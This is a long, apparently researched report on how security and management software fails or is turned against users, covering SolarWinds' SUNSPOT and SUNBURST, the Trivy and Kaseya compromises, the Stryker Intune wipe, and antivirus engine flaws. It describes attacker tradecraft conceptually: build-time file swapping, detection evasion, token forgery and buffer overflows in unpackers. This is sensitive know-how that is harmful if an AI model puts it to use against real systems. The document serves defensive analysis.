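Some Cloudflare customers chose to fail open during the November outage by sending visitors straight to their own servers. Aaron Turner of IANS Research, a security advisory firm, told Krebs on Security (2025) that several well-known sites had done this during a window of about eight hours, well over twice as long as the main outage. Attackers could have seen the change in public address records and known that the usual protection was gone. One company Turner was working with saw a huge increase in logged activity and was still trying to work out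 how much of it was malicious. Turner did not identify any sites that attackers had broken into.

A defence that fails open can also fail unnoticed. Windows Central's *Microsoft Defender is crashing on some PCs, but there is a fix* reports that in August 2026 users found Defender crashing a few seconds into a scan, apparently because of a faulty update. Their computers otherwise kept working, so someone who did not try to run a scan might never have known that anything was wrong.

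Whether a defence should fail open or fail closed depends on what it protects. Cloudflare's Access service checks people's identities before letting them into a company's internal applications. In the November outage it failed closed, and most people who tried to log in got an error page. That was inconvenient, but failing open would have let anyone in. Bot scores matter much less, and it is better for a website to run without them for an afternoon than to go offline.

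Continuing to use the last version that worked is often better than either option. Cloudflare calls this failing stale and now does it where it can. It would have prevented most of the harm in November, since the previous feature file was only minutes old. However, an old file gradually becomes less useful as attackers change their methods.

None of these options would have helped McAfee's customers, because each depends on the software detecting an error, and McAfee's scanner had none to detect. To be safe in that case, the scanner would have needed a limit on what it could do by itself, such as a ban on removing files Windows needs to run.

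### Who escaped, and why

Some customers received the same faulty data as everyone else in these incidents but were unharmed because they had not given the tool authority to act on it. Defender deleted no shortcuts for organisations that had set the macro rule only to record matches. On Cloudflare's older proxy, the November fault did not affect customers whose rules did not use the bot score.

Fast distribution also mattered, because McAfee's console and Cloudflare's network delivered their faulty files before anyone understood what was wrong. One of Bruneau's readers said they tried McAfee's new rules on a small group of computers first, and that this had worked well for them.

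A tool with the authority to stop activity and rapid distribution causes an outage only when it also makes a mistake and has no safe way to handle it. Cloudflare produces a feature file every five minutes, or more than 100,000 a year, and almost all of them cause no trouble. CrowdStrike's July 2024 update met all these conditions. Weston's remedy is to move the code that reads such files out of the kernel. This addresses that kind of crash, but it would not have protected McAfee's or Cloudflare's customers, because those tools caused outages using only their ordinary powers.

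## How do attackers turn trusted management software against its users?

Attackers can turn the ordinary powers of management software against its users. They can tamper with the product before its maker sends it out, so that customers install the attackers' code themselves. Intruders used this method, called a supply-chain compromise, with Orion in 2020. Attackers can also take over the console from which administrators send commands, as criminals did with Kaseya's software in 2021 and attackers appear to have done at Stryker in 2026.

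### The break-in at SolarWinds

The US and British governments blame the Orion attack on Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023). SolarWinds, the Texan company that makes Orion, could not establish exactly how or when the intruders got in. It first gave the date as 4 September 2019 (Krebs on Security, 2021), the earliest activity investigators had found by then. A few months later SolarWinds said the intruders had been in its development systems and Microsoft 365 accounts for at least nine months before October 2019, which puts the break-in at about January 2019 or earlier.

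According to SolarWinds, the intruders probably got in through a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or a trick such as a phishing email. Once inside, they learned how SolarWinds made its software by reading some employees' email and copying files that the company believes contained source code for Orion and other products.

In October 2019, SolarWinds sent customers an Orion release without noticing that the intruders had changed it. The changes seem only to have tested whether the intruders could get code into the product. They spent the next few months preparing the actual attack.

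### A file swapped while Orion was being built

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a build server turns it into the program that customers run. SolarWinds kept Orion's source code in a repository, which records every change. The intruders put a program called SUNSPOT on a build server instead of altering the repository.

CrowdStrike, which SolarWinds had hired to help investigate, describes the malware in *SUNSPOT*. Every second, the SUNSPOT malware checked whether the server had started to build Orion. If it had, SUNSPOT replaced one of Orion's source files with a version that also contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for the intruders, which investigators named SUNBURST. The server built the altered file into Orion. When the build finished, SUNSPOT put the original file back.

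The main danger for the intruders was a failed build, because programmers would have looked for the cause. SUNSPOT therefore swapped the file only if the original was exactly the version the intruders expected. They also suppressed warnings their code might have produced during the build, and gave themselves a way to stop SUNSPOT without leaving a half-finished change behind.

SolarWinds then signed the finished program, as it did with every release, so the malicious updates passed customers' signature checks. The intruders did not need to steal the signing key because they had changed the program before SolarWinds signed it.

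Reviewing the source code in the repository would not have exposed the backdoor either, because the altered file existed only on the build server and only during a build. Analyzing the compiled program could have revealed it, but the intruders had made this harder by giving their code names that resembled a genuine Orion feature. A more promising check is to build the program again on a separate system and compare the results.

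According to SolarWinds, the intruders began adding SUNBURST to Orion on 20 February 2020 and removed their code from the company's systems that June. Customers received the affected updates between March and June. SolarWinds did not find the backdoor in any of its more than 70 other products. By the time anyone discovered the attack, the company had been shipping clean versions of Orion for months, but customers who had installed one could still have intruders in their networks.

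### Two weeks of silence, then a choice of targets

FireEye, the American security company that discovered the attack, reported in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* that SUNBURST did nothing for 12 to 14 days after a customer installed the update. A customer who took the common precaution of trying the update on one server for a week would have seen nothing unusual and gone on to install it everywhere.

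After the delay, SUNBURST checked that the server belonged to an organisation's network. It then compared the software running there with a built-in list of antivirus products and malware analysis tools. If it found certain tools, it stopped and tried again later. It also changed a Windows setting to stop some security services from starting. This change normally requires administrator rights, so Orion's privileges helped to hide SUNBURST.

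If SUNBURST found no reason to stop, it looked up an internet address that the intruders controlled. The address included the victim's network name in encoded form, so the intruders could see whose server it was before they did anything else. Their reply could shut SUNBURST down permanently or direct it to another server for commands. It could then list files, run programs, change settings and restart the machine. It disguised these exchanges as the usage data that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds.

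For most recipients, the intruders went no further than the first contact. This restraint probably helped them stay hidden for so long, because each network they entered gave another security team a chance to notice them. A spy agency also has little to gain from most of the companies that monitor their networks with Orion.

It also made the damage hard to assess. CISA warned that a single contact with the intruders' address was not proof that anyone had used the backdoor. Organisations had to look for further contacts with a different server.

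### What Orion's accounts added

SUNBURST gave the intruders control of one server, and Orion's privileged accounts let them go further.

In several cases the intruders used their new privileges to attack the login system. Many organisations use single sign-on, in which an employee logs in once and receives a digitally signed token that email, file storage and other services accept. Whoever holds the signing key can make a valid token for anyone. Microsoft explained, in a passage quoted by Krebs on Security (2020), that the intruders could impersonate any of an organisation's users, including its most powerful administrators. They did not need the user's password or the code from the user's phone.

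Token signatures have the same weakness as Orion's signature. A valid signature shows that someone used the right key, but the services that accept the token can't tell who used it.

The intruders mainly wanted information, and CISA saw them target the email of important staff, including those who respond to break-ins. An organisation that discussed the intrusion by email might therefore have revealed its plans to the intruders, so CISA advised victims to communicate another way.

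The intruders also avoided depending on Orion for long. They added their own credentials to applications the victim already used in Microsoft's cloud, which gave them a way back in. FireEye found that they routinely removed their backdoors once they could log in remotely like an employee, and that they usually connected from IP addresses in the victim's own country. After that, there was little malicious software to find, so defenders had to notice genuine accounts doing something odd. CISA gives the example of someone in human resources opening a database of cyber threats.

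### Did SolarWinds tell customers to exempt Orion from antivirus scans?

A SolarWinds support page, last updated in November 2020, said that customers "would need to consider excluding" the folders of its Orion management software from antivirus scanning to prevent faults and slow performance. TechTarget's *SolarWinds struggles with response to supply chain attack* quotes the page at length. Costin Raiu, who led research at the antivirus company Kaspersky, called the advice "nuts". A disclaimer at the bottom of the page described its contents as suggestions that might come from third parties.

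The practical reason for the advice was that antivirus software can easily mistake a network monitor for an attacker, since many attackers also log in to other machines and run scripts on them. SolarWinds' *Files and directories to exclude from antivirus scanning for Orion Platform products* (2018), revised in January 2025, lists false positives set off by one of Orion's inventory scripts. The page now describes exclusions as "not necessary" and tells customers to assess files before exempting them, but it still suggests turning off active scanning during installation if an antivirus product blocks Orion's files.

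The advice to exempt Orion from antivirus scanning may have helped the malicious code go undetected, as Krebs on Security suggested, but it probably made little difference to the original infection. Antivirus products had no rule for SUNBURST before December 2020, and the file carried a valid signature from a well-known company. The intruders also checked for security software, so they probably did not expect every customer to exempt Orion. An exempt folder would have been more useful to them after the infection, as a place to put other tools.

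The advice was still a bad idea, because customers who followed it would stop checking one of the most powerful programs on their networks and trust that anything SolarWinds sent them was safe.

### How FireEye found the backdoor

FireEye discovered the attack because it was one of the victims. *FireEye Breach Discovery* (r-dube, 2021) reconstructs the discovery from press reports. The intruders had an employee's username and password but also needed a second proof of identity, so they tried to register a phone in the employee's name. FireEye's system automatically alerted the employee and the security team to the new device. The employee said the phone belonged to someone else.

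Investigators found that intruders had got into FireEye's network and reached the tools the company uses to test its clients' defences. The investigators then looked for how the intruders had got in. In Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020), Charles Carmakal, an executive at FireEye's incident response arm, says they went through 50,000 lines of source code to establish that the SolarWinds software contained a backdoor. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, and FireEye published its findings the next day.

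By then the backdoor had been in circulation for more than eight months. SolarWinds later identified two earlier customer requests for help that may have been related to SUNBURST. It had investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies without finding the cause.

The alert that finally worked was a routine notice about a new phone, sent to someone who could tell at once that it was wrong. The intruders had defeated the checks on software, but they still had to pass a check on people that had nothing to do with Orion or malicious code. FireEye also had the staff to investigate much further than most companies could have.

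### Why US agencies had to disconnect Orion

On Sunday 13 December, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to immediately disconnect or switch off the affected versions of Orion. The agencies had until noon the next day to report any sign of the backdoor. CISA described disconnection as the only remedy known at the time.

Users normally fix a flaw in a product by installing an update from its maker, but here the intruders had used SolarWinds's own updates to get in. CISA told agencies not to install any new version until it gave further instructions. This was sensible because, according to TechTarget, researchers could still download update packages containing the backdoor from the company's website on the Monday evening, a day after the announcement.

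Agencies that disconnected Orion lost a tool for monitoring their networks just when they needed to look for intruders. Switching a server off too quickly could also destroy evidence in its memory, so CISA told agencies with the necessary skills to copy the memory and disks first.

Disconnecting Orion did not remove intruders who had already moved to other machines or created new credentials, so CISA's first order also covered the machines that Orion monitored.

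Within two days, several technology companies had arranged for the intruders' domain name to point to an internet address belonging to Microsoft. That address was on a list built into SUNBURST that made it shut down permanently, so any copy that later looked up the domain would disable itself. CISA warned that this would not help victims whose intruders had already moved to a different server.

In January 2021 CISA allowed agencies with no sign of further intrusion to rebuild Orion and use it again. The National Security Agency had examined the new version and confirmed that the malicious code, SUNBURST, was gone. CISA warned that running Orion still carried some risk, because the intruders had spent a long time with its code and were well placed to find ordinary flaws that removing SUNBURST would not fix.

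### 18,000 recipients and about 100 victims

The figure most often cited for the attack is 18,000, the maximum number of customers that could have downloaded an affected version of Orion. SolarWinds had 300,000 customers across all its products, and the intruders broke into far fewer than 18,000 organisations.

Some of those customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers with no internet connection, where SUNBURST could not reach the intruders. Among the rest, SolarWinds used a sample of internet address lookups to estimate how many servers had communicated with the intruders' command server. It concluded that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, or about one in 180 of those who downloaded the update.

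In February 2021 the White House said that the intruders had compromised at least nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*). This was only slightly more than SolarWinds' estimate, which the company had an interest in keeping low. The two counts may cover different things, because CISA found that the intruders also got into some organisations without Orion, by guessing passwords or using poorly protected administrator accounts.

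The lower number measures the espionage, while the higher one is closer to the number of organisations that had given SolarWinds' update channel enough access to harm them. Most of those with a working connection were spared because the intruders chose not to go further, not because of any defence. SUNBURST could delete files, stop programs and restart machines, and its makers could have used those commands to disrupt thousands of networks at once.

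### The case against SolarWinds

In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the case and let only a narrow set of fraud claims continue, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025).

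The SEC dropped its remaining claims on 20 November 2025. SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of the agency's discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the SEC can't bring the same claims again. The case was about statements to investors, and no court ruled on whether SolarWinds had protected its build system well enough.

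### Trivy, a security scanner that leaked passwords

Trivy is a free vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. Many software teams run it automatically whenever they build a program, to find components with known weaknesses. The build system usually holds passwords and keys because it has to fetch code and publish the finished product, and a scanner that runs there can often read them.

On 19 March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy through Aqua's release channels. They also tampered with the add-ons that run Trivy on GitHub, a service where programmers store and build code. Teams choose a version of an add-on by its label, and the attackers moved nearly all the labels to malicious code. A team that had deliberately stayed on an old version could therefore receive the malicious one without changing anything.

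The attackers' code searched the build system's memory and files for secrets, such as the keys to cloud accounts, and sent them out. It then let the real scan run, so the results looked normal.

The malicious version of the Trivy scanner was available for about three hours, and that of its main add-on for about 12. SolarWinds had distributed SUNBURST for months, but the Trivy attackers needed much less time because automated builds run around the clock and copying a password takes moments. Removing the bad version did not protect a team whose keys the attackers already had, so the team had to replace every secret that the scanner could have read.

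Aqua had suffered a break-in a few weeks earlier. It replaced its credentials afterward, but not completely, and the attackers kept enough access to come back.

As with Orion, not every team that ran the malicious code suffered a break-in. The European Commission was one confirmed victim. The EU's cybersecurity service traced a theft of data from the Commission's Amazon cloud account to a key stolen through Trivy. The attack also spread to other software. Within days, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting programs to AI language models, and its developers traced the likely cause to their use of Trivy. People who had never installed Trivy could then have their passwords stolen because a supplier had used it to check for weaknesses.

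### Kaseya: one console, many companies

An attacker who controls a management console can turn the product against its users without altering it. Kaseya's VSA, for example, is remote management software sold largely to firms that look after computers for other businesses, such as dentists' offices and small shops that may have no IT staff of their own. Such a firm can install software on all its clients' machines from a single VSA server.

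On 2 July 2021, just before a holiday weekend in the United States, a criminal group called REvil exploited flaws in VSA servers that were open to the internet. The flaws let the attackers get past the login and give commands as if they were administrators. They used VSA to install ransomware disguised as a routine Kaseya update. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key.

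The Kaseya attackers broke into servers that customers ran themselves, then used the product's normal functions. Kaseya found no sign that anyone had tampered with its source code or the updates it sent to customers. The SolarWinds attack differed in this respect, although people often call both supply-chain attacks.

Kaseya estimated that the attack affected fewer than 60 of its direct customers and fewer than 1,500 businesses that those customers served. If the true numbers are close to these limits, the attackers reached an average of about 25 businesses through each captured console. REvil claimed to have infected more than a million computers and demanded $70 million to unlock them all. The group had reason to exaggerate, and its count isn't directly comparable with Kaseya's because one business can have many computers.

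The number of businesses is also a poor measure of how much each one mattered. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop had to close most of its roughly 800 shops because a supplier used VSA to manage their tills.

Kaseya, like SolarWinds, had asked customers to exempt some of its folders from antivirus scanning, and the attackers put their ransomware in one of those folders. They also used VSA to turn off parts of Microsoft's antivirus software before the encryption began. The exemption plausibly did more harm here than with Orion, because ransomware behaves in ways that antivirus software often recognises.

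Dutch researchers had privately told Kaseya about the flaws in April, and the company was still fixing them when REvil attacked. Kaseya shut down its own cloud servers as a precaution and told customers to switch theirs off. About three weeks later, it obtained a key to unlock the victims' files.

### Stryker and the remote-wipe command

The attackers who wiped Stryker's devices through Intune in March 2026 reportedly did so by taking over an administrator's account. Intune can't distinguish the real administrator from someone else using the account, so the attackers apparently didn't need ransomware or a flaw in the management software.

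Handala, a group that Western researchers link to Iran, said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems and stolen 50 terabytes of data. Press reports put the number of wiped devices at nearly 80,000. The lower figure is more believable, because Handala wanted publicity and had reason to exaggerate, but it is still an estimate from an unnamed source. Even at that figure, the attack would be one of the largest known uses of a company's own management software against it.

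Stryker said the attack disrupted its ordering, manufacturing and shipping, but that its medical devices remained safe to use. Some employees had enrolled their own phones in Intune to read work email, and reportedly lost their personal data too. Enrollment allowed Stryker to erase their phones, so anyone who took over the company's Intune console could also erase them.

The wipe reportedly took about three hours, early in the morning in Europe and the middle of the night at Stryker's American headquarters. An intruder wiping 80,000 devices uses the same command as an administrator wiping one lost laptop, but no IT department has a routine reason to erase most of its company's computers overnight. Limiting the number of devices or requiring a second person's approval could have blocked the mass wipe while still allowing routine ones.

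## How can antivirus software itself be the way in?

Someone who wants to break into a hospital ward computer can email a file to a nurse. Even if the nurse never opens it, the antivirus software will, because it has to read the file to judge whether it is malicious. If the code that reads the file has a flaw, the attacker may be able to take over the antivirus program and use all its access to the computer.

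### Why scanners are hard to write safely

An antivirus product's engine is the part that examines files. *Breaking Antivirus Software* (Koret, 2014) reports that engines are commonly written in C or C++, languages that do not stop a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved. It also reports that engines commonly scan a file as soon as another program uses it, and that they unpack archives and compressed programs to look inside.

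Antivirus scanners have to understand hundreds of file types, according to *Attacking Antivirus* (Xue, 2008). A PDF reader can refuse anything that is not a proper PDF, but a scanner has to cope with obscure and damaged files too, since attackers would otherwise hide malicious programs in them.

Xue found that most of the antivirus engine flaws known by 2008 were in the code that unpacks files. To unpack an archive, an engine typically uses numbers in the file to calculate how much memory the contents will need, reserves that much, and copies the contents in. An attacker can choose those numbers, and if one is too large for the engine's arithmetic, the result can wrap round to a small number, like a car's mileage counter passing its highest reading. The engine then reserves too little memory and overwrites the data stored after that memory.

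The scanner may crash, but if the attacker has chosen the overwriting data carefully, the computer may run the attacker's instructions with the scanner's rights. On Windows, the scanner often runs as SYSTEM, the account Windows uses for its own services, and some vendors have unpacked files in the kernel. The CrowdStrike bug of 2024 was less dangerous in this respect because it could only read memory.

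### The Witty worm, March 2004

Attackers had used a flaw of this general kind four years before Xue's paper. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) traces one that began to spread at about 8:45 p.m. Pacific time on Friday 19 March 2004. It attacked RealSecure, BlackICE and other products from Internet Security Systems (ISS). These products inspected network traffic for signs of attack, so a malicious packet could exploit the flaw just by reaching one of them. The security firm eEye had found the flaw earlier that month, and the worm appeared the day after eEye disclosed the flaw.

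Witty infected about 12,000 computers, nearly all of those running the vulnerable software, according to the San Diego supercomputer centre where Shannon and Moore worked (SDSC, 2004). According to a later reconstruction reported by eWeek, the worm spread to them from a single machine in just over an hour.

The worm also destroyed data. According to CAIDA, Shannon and Moore's research group, an infected computer sent 20,000 packets to random addresses and then overwrote a random part of its own disk. It repeated this until someone restarted it or it crashed permanently. Computers without an ISS product were immune.

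Shannon and Moore counted infections with a network telescope, a large block of internet addresses that hardly anyone uses. Traffic arriving there comes mostly from programs that pick addresses at random. Mikko (2004) argued in *Witty once more*, a post from the antivirus company F-Secure, that the figure of 12,000 was too low. Mikko suggested that some computers had damaged themselves before they could be noticed, and that others were behind firewalls that blocked the worm's packets.

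The objection about firewalls is stronger. The telescope covered about one in 256 internet addresses, so a computer that sent 20,000 packets would on average have hit it about 80 times before damaging its own disk. But the telescope would have missed any computer whose packets never left the company network, so the true number was probably higher than 12,000, though nobody knows by how much.

Researchers also disagreed about how the worm started so quickly. Shannon and Moore thought its author had probably prepared a list of vulnerable computers. Errata Security (2014) calls this theory wrong and argues that monitoring made the computers much easier to hit. ISS products often monitored a whole network's traffic, so a packet addressed to any machine on that network could infect the monitoring computer. Errata estimates that the US military monitored so many addresses that one of the worm's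 first random packets would have hit them by chance.

### What researchers found from 2008 to 2017

Xue, who worked at the security company Nevis Networks, counted 165 reported flaws in antivirus software over four years, with the yearly count rising from 9 in 2004 to 60 in 2007. Part of the rise may be due to more people looking for flaws. Xue found several more in popular products, mostly by fuzzing, which means giving a program many damaged files to see which ones make it crash.

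There were also flaws outside the engines. Some were in the management interface or in components the product added to the web browser, and others let an ordinary user of the computer gain full control of it. Xue names 12 vendors whose products had let any user alter their installed files. A user who replaced one of those files could have Windows run any program as SYSTEM. Xue thought this mistake had become rare by 2008. *Using Malware's Self-Defence Mechanism to Harden Defence and Remediation Tools* (Pan, 2018) summarises Xue's remedies as secure development, audits, fuzzing and prompt updates.

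Tavis Ormandy, a Google researcher working independently, spent more than a year studying antivirus software from the British company Sophos. His first paper on it, *Sophail*, argued that a security product should withstand close inspection and that vendors used secrecy to avoid it. The paper examined the core engine of Sophos Antivirus 9.5 for Windows, according to Dark Reading's *Google Researcher Dissects Sophos Antivirus Software* (2011). Ormandy told other researchers in *Sophos Antivirus Review* (2011) that Sophos had promised several design changes in its next major release.

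For a second *Sophail* paper, in 2012, Ormandy developed an attack that took full control of a computer without a password or any action by its user, and that could have spread as a worm. The flaws affected Sophos's products for Windows, Mac and Linux. Sophos also licensed its engine to other companies, which built it into routers, web proxies and the gateways that employees use to connect from home. Ormandy does not say how many products contained the licensed engine.

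Ormandy also found that the Sophos product made other programs easier to attack. Windows places programs at unpredictable positions in memory so that an attacker cannot know where anything is, but Sophos loaded a component into every program at a fixed position, which largely defeated this protection. A product manager told Ormandy that this was for "performance reasons", although Sophos later said the remark was a misunderstanding and did not reflect its security team's view. The company's updater, which ran as SYSTEM, also loaded code from a folder that any user could write to, much the same mistake that Xue had thought was dying out.

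CERT/CC's *Sophos Antivirus contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2012) treated the flaws in Sophos Antivirus as new and separate from those of 2011. Prince's *Security Researcher Finds Critical Flaws in Sophos Anti-Virus Engine* (2012) reported that Sophos had patched the reported flaws by 7 November 2012. Sophos said no attackers were using them, according to Silicon UK.

Google Project Zero (2016), a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, found similar problems in products from the American vendor Symantec. One flaw was in the code that unpacked programs compressed with ASPack. On Mac and Linux, the flaw gave an attacker full administrator rights, and on Windows it corrupted the kernel's memory. Because Symantec's driver intercepted all file activity, an attacker could exploit the flaw just by emailing someone a file or sending them a link.

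The flaws affected all 17 of Symantec's business products and eight of its Norton products, according to *Google Found Disastrous Symantec and Norton Vulnerabilities* (Hackett, 2016). All 25 had the same weakness because they shared an engine. For one of the flaws, the public database GCVE lists separate fixes for desktop software, SharePoint servers and two kinds of mail server, among others, so a company that used several of these had several updates to install.

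In May 2017 Project Zero's Natalie Silvanovich and Tavis Ormandy found a comparable flaw in the Malware Protection Engine, which Microsoft used in Defender and several other security products. The engine ran suspicious scripts in its own interpreter to see what they did. An error in that interpreter let a hostile script take over the engine, which ran as SYSTEM. Again, the victim did not need to open the file. Microsoft released a fix within days, and most computers installed it automatically.

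### Flaws that attackers used in 2025 and 2026

Most of the flaws that attackers are known to have recently exploited in defensive products help only intruders who already have some access.

On 3 April 2026 an anonymous researcher called Nightmare Eclipse published BlueHammer, working attack code for a flaw in Microsoft Defender. Help Net Security's *Researcher drops two more Microsoft Defender zero-days* (2026) reports the researcher's claim that an attempt to report the flaw to Microsoft had been unsuccessful. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 14 April and credited two other people with reporting it. Two days later Nightmare Eclipse published two more tools, RedSun and UnDefend.

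CISA keeps a list of flaws for which it has evidence of real attacks. It added the BlueHammer flaw on 22 April, according to GCVE. On 20 May, it added two more Defender flaws, which appear to be the ones behind RedSun and UnDefend. The descriptions overlap, but Microsoft had not confirmed the match, according to The Hacker News (2026).

One of the May flaws gives an attacker SYSTEM rights, and the other can stop Defender from working properly, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)*. The first involves links, which are disk entries that point to another file. Defender's engine did not properly check where a link led before using the file. A person with an ordinary account could exploit this because the engine can access files that the person cannot. An intruder who tricked a nurse into running a program would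 start with only the nurse's rights, but could use such a flaw to gain control of the whole computer.

The evidence that these tools worked in practice is weaker than their place on CISA's list might suggest. Huntress (2026), a security company, found all three on a victim's computer during an intrusion. However, Defender blocked BlueHammer, RedSun produced no result, and the intruders used UnDefend incorrectly, according to a second-hand account by the blog Saltdata. Attackers may have had more success in other intrusions, and successful intrusions are less likely to leave a clear record.

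Microsoft's May updates also fixed a memory error in Defender that could let someone with no account on a computer run code on it. This flaw resembles the one Project Zero found in 2017 more closely than the other 2026 Defender flaws do. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Apex One, from the Japanese vendor Trend Micro, protects a company's computers and is run from a central server. In August 2025 Trend Micro warned that attackers had tried to use a flaw in the product's management console that let them run commands without logging in. Help Net Security's *Actively exploited Trend Micro Apex One flaw gets CISA warning (CVE-2026-34926)* reports that in May 2026 the company confirmed at least one attempt to use a different flaw, a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use.

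Flaws in how antivirus software handles links and file paths differ from the memory errors that Ormandy and Project Zero had emphasised, and rewriting an engine in a memory-safe language would not remove them. Attackers may prefer these flaws because they are usually more reliable to exploit. Attackers may also be using memory errors in scanners, with defenders rarely noticing because they rely partly on the scanner to detect attacks.

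### AI tools and 22-year-old bugs

ClamAV is a free antivirus engine maintained by the American company Cisco. Anyone can read its source code, so it offers the best public view of what AI bug-finding is doing to scanners. Release notes from ClamAV (2026) list 25 newly numbered flaws between March and November 2026: one in March, seven in July, seven in August and ten in November. The oldest had been in the engine since 2004. Nearly all were in code that reads or unpacks a particular kind of file, as Xue would have predicted. (The notes credit a Feng Xue, presumably the same person, with finding or helping to find five of them.)

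ClamAV credits an AI developer or a named automated tool for six of the 25. The AI company Anthropic and the security firm Trail of Bits found three, an automated engine at the Chinese company Tencent found two, and Xue found one with a tool called XGPT. The real share may be higher, because people who use AI do not always mention it.

One of the three flaws Anthropic found was in ClamAV's code for unpacking ASPack files, the same format involved in the Symantec flaw. It had been there since 2007, so nobody had reported it in the ten years since Project Zero showed that this kind of code was worth checking.

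Another ClamAV flaw, in the code for reading 7z archives, dated from 2009. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8DRZW7VM · cisco-talos/clamav* (2026) records that its model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw by analysing the code, without producing a file that triggered it. Trail of Bits confirmed it and told ClamAV's maintainers on 9 April. Anthropic dates the patch to 7 May, but ClamAV did not include it in a numbered release until 1 July. ClamAV's code is public, so for almost eight weeks an attacker could probably have studied the patch while most users still had the flaw.

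So far AI seems to have helped ClamAV's users more than it has harmed them. The maintainers have fixed all 25 flaws and mention no attacks in their notes. But attackers can use the same notes to find weaknesses in older versions, and other products include the same engine. According to the security company Wiz, a flaw in how ClamAV read another archive format, ALZ, also affected Cisco's commercial endpoint product on Windows, Mac and Linux.

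Much less is known about closed engines. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* reports that a system of more than 100 AI agents, which the company built to check its own code, helped researchers find 16 flaws. These were in the parts of Windows that handle networking and logins, so we can infer little from them about Defender's engine.

### How much do fast updates help?

Vendors can reply that every large program has flaws, and that antivirus products update themselves faster than almost anything else on a computer. Microsoft calls prompt patching one of the most effective ways to reduce exposure, especially now that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws. The 2017 repair is a good example. By contrast, the other five flaws in CISA's notice of 20 May 2026 dated from 2008 to 2010, so attackers were apparently still finding computers that lacked fixes more than 15 years old.

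Who runs the product also affects how a flaw gets fixed. Trend Micro repaired the cloud version of Apex One during maintenance in April 2026, according to a notice published on 21 May by JVN (2026), a Japanese government-backed database. Customers who ran their own Apex One server had to install a patch. A company whose router contains another firm's scanning engine may also have to wait for the router's maker to act.

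Fast updates can't protect customers until a fix exists. BlueHammer was public for 11 days before Microsoft fixed it. If RedSun and UnDefend match the flaws that CISA listed in May, they were public for almost five weeks before Microsoft issued its advisories. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft security advisory (AV26-489)* (2026) dates those advisories to 18 and 19 May. When Witty struck in 2004, a fix was already available, but ISS's customers had had about a day since eEye's announcement to install it.

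A fix can also be incomplete. In July 2026 Microsoft repaired RoguePlanet, a flaw in Defender's engine. In August an attack called ShieldBreak got around the repair, and Microsoft fixed that in September, according to the security company Cyderes. Arghire (2026) reported in *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* that on 8 September, the day of Microsoft's monthly updates, Nightmare Eclipse published ShieldCrash, which gives an attacker SYSTEM rights even on computers with the September patches.

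Attackers can interfere with the updates as well. Later that month, *Cette nouvelle faille zero-day peut condamner Microsoft Defender* (Claessens, 2026) described BigDiskBuster, an attack that temporarily fills a computer's disk so that Defender has no room to download new rules. The attacker must already be able to run a program on the computer. Defender keeps running, but as its rules age, it becomes less likely to recognise whatever the attacker brings in next.

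## Does sharing the same defence lower the risk or concentrate it?

Sharing a defence can both lower the risk and concentrate it. A vendor with thousands of customers can learn from an attack on one of them and protect the rest, so each customer may be safer. But if the product fails, it can fail for all of them at once. Dividing organisations among several products makes it much less likely that all of them fail at once, but more likely that a large group does.

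### The monoculture argument

When many computers run the same program, a flaw in one copy is in every copy. The risk is similar to that of a monoculture in farming, where a single variety of a crop is planted and one disease can destroy all of it. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known version of this argument, about Microsoft Windows. Nearly all desktop computers ran Windows, so a worm that worked on one would work on almost any other it reached.

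Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy, which means having spares, from diversification, which means using different kinds of software. Spares protect against random faults such as a broken disk, but a spare computer doesn't help if it runs the same software and an attack can reach both machines, so organisations need both. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry, and claimed that this would remove the monoculture risk.

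The trade association that published the report had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, although it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security firm @stake after co-writing the report, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

The argument applies to defensive products as well as operating systems. An article from the computing research association USENIX described the Witty worm of 2004 as a direct attack on the immune system of the computers it infected. After the CrowdStrike outage, Zuckerman (2024), in *When monoculture leads to monofailure*, compared the world's computers to the potato crop that failed in Ireland in the 1840s. Dekker points out that China, Russia and Iran escaped direct harm in 2024 because they avoid American software for political reasons. That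 diversity was between countries, and organisations within each country may well share some other product.

### Schneier's doubts and the Air Force's monoculture

An early objection to diversity was that it makes more work for defenders. RedMonk's *Monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) argued that a company running two operating systems has to watch for flaws in both.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010), who co-wrote the 2003 report, still considered monocultures dangerous but found three flaws in the argument. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their settings, firewalls and missing patches, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive. Running two systems doesn't cost twice as much as running one, but it takes more expertise, and one system locked down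 by experts is safer than two set up by less expert staff. Third, a company can buy only a little diversity. Schneier thought two products were "little better than one", and noted that a network with both is open to attacks on either.

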